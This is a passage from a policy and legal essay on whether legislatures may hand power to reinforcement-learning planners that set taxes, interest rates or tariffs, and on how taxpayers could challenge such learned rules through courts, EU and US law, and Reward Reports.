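Finally, insisting on the right procedure can hurt people. If a planner's schedule would lift 100,000 children out of poverty, waiting for a vote would keep them poor for longer. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that good ends can sometimes justify the use of illegitimate power. South Africa's apartheid government had no right to rule, but it was still justified in enforcing the law against murder. A planner's results might similarly justify following its rules in an emergency, though people could still object to being ruled by it.

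### When may a legislature hand over power?

Central bank independence is the best precedent for a learned planner. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out conditions under which a democracy may give power to central bankers and other officials whom voters can't remove. He wrote about human officials, but each condition can also be applied to a planner.

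The legislature must be able to state a clear goal and check whether the agency is meeting it. RL suits this requirement because a planner can't start training without an exact goal, but the legislature has to supply that precision. An engineer who chooses the weights on inflation and unemployment, as Wang, Feinstein and Chen did, has set part of the goal.

Society's preferences about the goal should also be reasonably stable. Most people want low inflation most of the time. They disagree much more about redistribution, and elections regularly change which view prevails.

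Independence should solve a commitment problem, in which politicians are tempted to abandon an aim that the public wants them to keep. Interest rates fit this well. Software might even be more reliable than a committee here, because political pressure can't change a fixed learned policy, although it can sway the people with permission to retrain it. Income tax is different, because a new government that changes the tax schedule is often doing what it told voters it would do.

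Tucker also requires confidence that the agency's tools will work, and a community of outside experts who can judge its performance. Central banks have decades of experience with interest rates and many academic critics, while the results for learned planners come mostly from simulators. In one simulator, never changing the interest rate did almost as well as a standard rule.

The agency should not make major choices about distribution or values. A tax planner would make such choices, since distributing money is much of what an income tax does. Interest rates also affect savers and borrowers differently, but a legislature can offset this through taxes and benefits. If it had also handed taxes to a planner, it would have lost its main way to do that.

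Two further conditions are that legislators must be able to oversee the agency and that its leaders should value public esteem enough to stick to their task. If British inflation misses its target by more than one percentage point, the governor of the Bank of England has to explain why in a public letter to the finance minister. A learned policy can't write that letter or lose its reputation, so a named official would have to answer for it and understand it well enough to do so.

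Tucker adds that the law should specify in advance what happens in an emergency that the agency's mandate doesn't cover. For a planner, such emergencies would include conditions unlike anything in its training. For instance, Hinterlang and Tänzer's data ended just before the 2008 financial crisis, so a central bank that relied on their rule would have needed to know who could override the rule and when.

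By these standards, a legislature could reasonably let a planner adjust interest rates within a narrow range if the evidence improved. It could not hand over the whole income tax, even by passing a law, because the planner would still be making the choice about distribution. But it could treat the planner's schedule as a draft, and debate and vote on it every year. The second nurse would then have the same standing as the first. Her representative would also have to explain to her why her income is taxed at a higher rate than a larger one, and the simulator's output would not be an adequate explanation.

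## How can people challenge a rule that a learning system has set?

Most rights of appeal let someone dispute a decision about one person, but a planner usually sets a rule for everybody. A homeowner who thinks the city has overvalued her house can appeal with photographs and the sale prices of similar houses. If the city instead doubles the tax rate for everyone, that evidence is useless, because her bill is correct under the new rate.

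Two tax cases from Denver show how US constitutional law distinguishes general rules from decisions about individuals. In 1908, the Supreme Court held that property owners had a right to a hearing when the city charged them for paving their street. In 1915, it held that nobody had such a right when Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) cites both cases for the principle that hearings are for small numbers of people affected on individual grounds. Justice Holmes wrote in the 1915 case that people's protection against a general rule is their power over those who make it. Voters would have that power over a planner only if someone they can remove is responsible for it.

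The same system can involve both individual decisions and general rules. In Greece, selecting a traveller for a COVID-19 test was an individual decision, while grey-listing a country set a rule for everyone coming from it.

Individual decisions are also easier to check for mistakes than rules are. Coglianese and Lehr report that the Supreme Court accepted a procedure for stopping disability benefits partly because appeals reversed only 3.3 per cent of the decisions made under it. Another court called an error rate of 74.6 per cent unacceptably high. A tax rate of 30 per cent can't be checked this way, because there is no agreed correct rate to compare it with.

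### What European law covers

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, people can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

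The right to human review under Article 22 of the GDPR does little for someone who objects to a learned tax schedule. If software calculates her bill, an official might check that it used the right income, but would then apply the same rates. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 by holding that a credit score can itself be a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But a credit score is still about one person, unlike a tax schedule, which sets rates for all taxpayers.

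The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that decide who qualifies for public benefits, loans or a school place, and people affected by such decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role. The list does not include systems that set taxes, tariffs or interest rates. A system that decides whether a family falls below the income limit for housing benefit would be high-risk, but a planner that sets the limit probably would not, although it could affect far more families.

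The obligations for high-risk systems don't apply yet either. An amendment postponed them in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### The case that US law can cope

Coglianese and Lehr describe a system very like a planner, in which the US workplace safety agency builds a simulator where employers learn the most profitable response to each possible regulation. A simulated regulator tries out regulations that programmers have written in advance and picks the one that scores best on the agency's objective. Coglianese and Lehr argue that existing law could accommodate this, provided that people specify the objective and can reject the result.

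The first legal obstacle is delegation. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which can delegate some of it to an agency only if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. Courts have accepted principles as vague as acting in the public interest, so Coglianese and Lehr reason that an objective precise enough for a computer must also pass. Courts are more hostile when Congress gives lawmaking power to private companies, but mainly because companies have their own interests, whereas an algorithm optimizes for the goal officials specify. Coglianese and Lehr compare algorithms to the thermometers officials use when deciding how to store fish.

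The comparison doesn't suit a planner very well. A fish has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it, but a tariff is only "best" relative to a particular reward and simulator. The argument about precision also assumes that Congress, or officials following its instructions, wrote the reward. If the law refers only to the public interest and a contractor decides how much weight to give equality, the precision comes from the contractor, who may have interests too. Coglianese and Lehr recognise part of this problem, warning that junior analysts could make far-reaching programming choices that senior officials don't understand.

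Another part of their argument is out of date. They expected courts to let agencies read an unclear law as permission to use machine learning, because courts then deferred to any reasonable reading by an agency. They warned that this could change, and the Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024. An agency would now have to convince a judge that the law allows it to use a planner.

An agency also has to give reasons for its rules. A court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem. Coglianese and Lehr think that an agency could satisfy this test by disclosing the objective, the optimisation method and the input variables, since courts usually defer to agencies on complicated models. But freedom-of-information law allows an agency to withhold a contractor's trade secrets, so the public might learn what the system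 maximised but not how it did so. The paper recommends that agencies publish more than the law requires, including the earlier versions they tried.

### Reasons that make sense, and comments nobody expected

Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, doubts that courts will accept a rule just because it rests on accurate predictions. Suppose an algorithm finds that lorry drivers with certain credit scores, genetic markers and family histories of alcohol abuse have more accidents, and an agency bases its licensing rule on this pattern. Bell expects courts to demand that the agency explain why these traits would make someone a dangerous driver. Drivers would also have an incentive to improve their credit scores instead of their driving. Anyone objecting to the proposed rule would have to show that the pattern was a coincidence or find the real cause, which is work the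 agency should have done.

An agency can answer this objection better with a planner than with a system that only finds correlations. The planner chooses a tax for its effects in the simulator, so the agency can investigate a puzzling feature by removing it. If the schedule has a dip in the middle, the agency can flatten the dip, let the simulated workers adjust, and report how much welfare falls. That would be the kind of reason Bell wants, one that connects the rule to its purpose. The agency could give such a reason even for the AI Economist's unexplained schedules, but it would be only as reliable as the simulator.

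Public comments can sometimes reveal something that the simulator leaves out, which no such test can do. US agencies normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and respond to the important ones before making the rule final. The legal scholar Mortazavi argues in the Columbia Law Review that the most useful comments are those that nobody anticipated. She criticizes software that sorts comments, which appeals to agencies because a single proposal can attract millions. A program that has learned from sorted examples is bad at creating new categories, so it could miss an unexpected concern even if hundreds of people raised it.

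Her argument matters even more when software also chooses the rule. In the earlier fishing example, a birdwatcher might point out that the planner's quota would leave too few fish for the seabirds. Retraining the planner in the same simulator would not help, because the simulator contains only fish. Someone would have to read the comment, decide that it mattered and rebuild the simulator.

If the agency changes its simulator in response to a comment, the new quota might differ so much from the proposed one that the agency has to start again, because US courts set aside a final rule that is not a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. People who write a rule by hand can often answer a comment by amending one clause, but a change to a simulator can alter every number the planner sets. This gives the agency a reason to decide that the comment wasn't important.

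### A tariff can fail whatever its effects

A court may not need to examine the reasons for a rule if whoever imposed it had no power to do so. In 2025, President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs under a 1977 law on emergency powers (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the law does not authorise tariffs. According to *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the court reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that a power to "regulate" imports doesn't necessarily include the power to tax them.

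The decision concerned the president's authority and did not depend on whether the tariffs had helped American industry or reduced drug smuggling. Even if the president had used a planner to choose the tariffs, and its simulator had shown that they would make every American richer, that law would not have authorized them.

This argument is attractive to claimants because they can make it without seeing any code or data. But winning may not change much. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* reports that the ruling affected over $130 billion in tariffs already collected, and that the administration imposed replacements under a different law within hours.

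Claimants also have to choose the right court. When the Supreme Court decided two appeals over tariffs together, it sent one back for dismissal because the court that first heard it had no jurisdiction, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs*. The tariffs were still struck down because the Supreme Court affirmed a lower court's decision against them in the other appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

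### How a taxpayer might attack a learned schedule

Now suppose a legislature has clearly authorized a tax agency to set income-tax rates with a planner, as long as the rates promote "the welfare of all residents" and no rate changes by more than two percentage points a year. A plumber who earns $100,000 discovers that she pays a higher rate on her next dollar than a surgeon who earns $300,000. She could challenge several parts of the system, and each challenge needs different evidence.

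| Target | Her argument | Evidence she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | A rate moved by more than two points | The published rates for both years |
| Objective | The reward ignores part of residents' welfare | The reward formula |
| Data | The records leave out people like her | A description of whose records the agency used |
| Simulator | It is wrong about how people respond to tax | The code and research on real behaviour |
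| Training | Runs that scored just as well gave her a lower rate | The results of every run |

A breach of the limits is the easiest to prove, because anyone can check it by subtracting one rate from another. As in the tariff case, nobody has to judge whether the schedule is good.

The objective is also fairly easy to attack if the agency publishes it. If the reward is equality times productivity, the plumber can object that it ignores how long people work, which surely affects their welfare. But a court that accepts "the public interest" as a guiding principle may accept almost any formula as a reasonable reading of "welfare".

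A taxpayer who challenges the data has to show both that it has a gap and that the gap affected her rate. The agency might have left out most self-employed people and still arrived at the same tax schedule. She can't find this out on her own, because other people's tax records are confidential by law.

The simulator probably affects her rate most, since the best tax depends so much on how people respond to it, but it is the hardest part to challenge. The agency will have its own economists to defend its assumptions, and judges are reluctant to choose between experts. Coglianese and Lehr quote a court that said challengers who "poke some holes" in a model haven't necessarily shown that better science exists. She would have a better chance if the agency had left out something important, such as people hiding income, because courts can strike down a rule when the agency has ignored an important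 part of the problem.

The argument about training may be the most promising technical challenge because it accepts the agency's whole model. Suppose the agency trained the planner ten times, and the welfare scores differed by less than 0.1 per cent, but the plumber's rate ranged from 28 to 39 per cent. If the agency adopted the run with 39 per cent, its own objective would provide almost no justification for the extra 11 points. The argument would not work if repeated training produced similar schedules, as it did for the AI Economist, and it depends on the agency having kept the other nine results.

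### When the rates keep moving

The plumber's rate may have changed by the time a judge hears her case. A learned policy can produce new rates every year just because it receives new economic figures. The agency may also have replaced the policy itself by retraining it.

US courts generally won't rule on a measure that is no longer in force. They make an exception for short-lived measures that are likely to affect the same person again, but the agency could reply that next year's schedule will be a different measure based on different data. A claim for a refund avoids this problem, since the plumber has still lost the money. But to prove her claim, she needs the version of the learned policy and the data that produced her rate. If the agency saved only the latest version, nobody can reconstruct how it set her rate.

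Coglianese and Lehr think US procedure requires an agency to repeat notice and comment whenever it reruns an algorithm and gets a different rule, which would give people a new chance to object each time. But agencies can skip this step for "good cause", and Coglianese and Lehr expect that they often could, because machine learning is most useful where conditions change quickly. An agency might instead make a single rule that the algorithm will set rates from now on. They consider this legally doubtful, since nobody would give reasons for each new rate. Bell likewise expects judges to be uncomfortable with opaque rules that change outside the normal procedure.

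A rule that never changes is easy to challenge but can be badly out of date. Bell also gives an example of this: in 2021, US officials were still using a grid from 1978 to judge whether enough jobs existed for a person claiming disability benefits.

### Reward Reports

People who challenge a learned rule need records that somebody made at the time. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a standard document that designers write before a system goes into use and update as it changes. It has six sections:

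- System details cover who runs the system and the dates when a reward function was in force.
- Optimisation intent covers the goal, the measures in the reward, other measures that people should monitor, and known failures.
- The institutional interface covers who is affected, whose role the system takes over, and whether people can contest its decisions.
- Implementation covers how the designers built and weighted the reward, what the system observes, and how they collected the data.
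- Evaluation covers the simulator, the range of its settings, and the test results.
- System maintenance covers the schedule for reviews, the events that trigger an extra review, and a change log.

The change log records each update, when it happened and what prompted it. The plumber could use those dates to identify which version of the planner set her rate, and she could find the simulator's assumptions in the evaluation section. In an earlier white paper, Gilbert and colleagues called such reports "design receipts" that could support people in court.

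One suggestion is that a group of affected people with the power to require an audit could trigger an extra review by demanding it. This would give people a real way to contest the system. The entry on recourse is much weaker because it only requires an agency to say whether and how people can contest the system's decisions, so an agency could truthfully answer "no" and still have a complete report.

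Reward Reports can also be used outside reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) uses them as an example of how to document any system that keeps adjusting to new data to pursue its designers' goal. Such systems could include Aave's risk oracles, whose code outsiders could not audit.

There is little sign that anyone has adopted Reward Reports. The researchers who proposed them wrote the example reports, which cover a game-playing system, film recommendations, traffic control and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. They worked with the chatbot's designers on the last one. No tax agency or central bank appears to have published a report. The project's repository on the code-sharing site GitHub has only 27 stars, and according to the project's website, many questions remain about where the framework applies.

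Lambert writes in *Deep RL Course documentation* that the companies behind many influential systems face little regulation, so "the burden of documentation falls on the public". But the public can't record training runs it never saw or rewards that the designers rejected in private. A legislature could solve this by making a full report a condition of using a planner.

### Making the rule easier to challenge

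Governments could also restrict the planner itself. A limit on how much it can change a rule prevents sudden jumps and is easy to enforce, but it prevents slow drift only if the change is measured from a fixed starting point. The limit also has to apply to whatever actually hurts people. Aave's limit did not, because it applied to a reference rate.

An expiry date shifts the burden from the plumber, who would otherwise have to win a court case to get rid of the schedule, to the agency, which must persuade the legislature to renew it. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, the law behind the replacement tariffs, allows an import surcharge of up to 15 per cent for up to 150 days, unless Congress extends it. Legislators may still renew a planner's schedule out of habit, particularly if they don't understand it.

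For an income tax, freezing the schedule is probably the best first step. The agency would run the planner, publish the rates as an ordinary table, and keep them until the legislature approved the next table. A taxpayer and a judge would then be arguing about a few fixed numbers, and the agency would know which version of the planner and its data to keep. The drawback is that the planner couldn't react in the middle of a crisis, which matters more for interest rates than for income tax. Freezing might barely affect the planner's performance, since the AI Economist's planner did just as well when it couldn't observe the economy.

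People can't tell from a frozen table why its rates were chosen, so someone outside the agency should also be able to rerun the simulation. Getting the same rates would show only that the agency followed its own method. Changing an assumption is more informative, because the plumber could learn whether her rate depends on one doubtful figure. If the data are confidential, an audit office or a court-appointed expert could rerun it.

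The outsider also needs to know that the agency has handed over the program it really used. Coglianese and Lehr mention a technique for this, called a cryptographic commitment. Before using a program, the agency publishes a short code calculated from it. The code reveals nothing about the program, but if the agency later shows the program to a court, the court can repeat the calculation and check whether the codes match.

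Few plumbers could pay for any of this. Coglianese and Lehr accept that people challenging an agency can't be expected to find an algorithm's faults alone or with a lawyer who knows little mathematics. They recommend that agencies bring in neutral statistical experts, even where the law doesn't require it.
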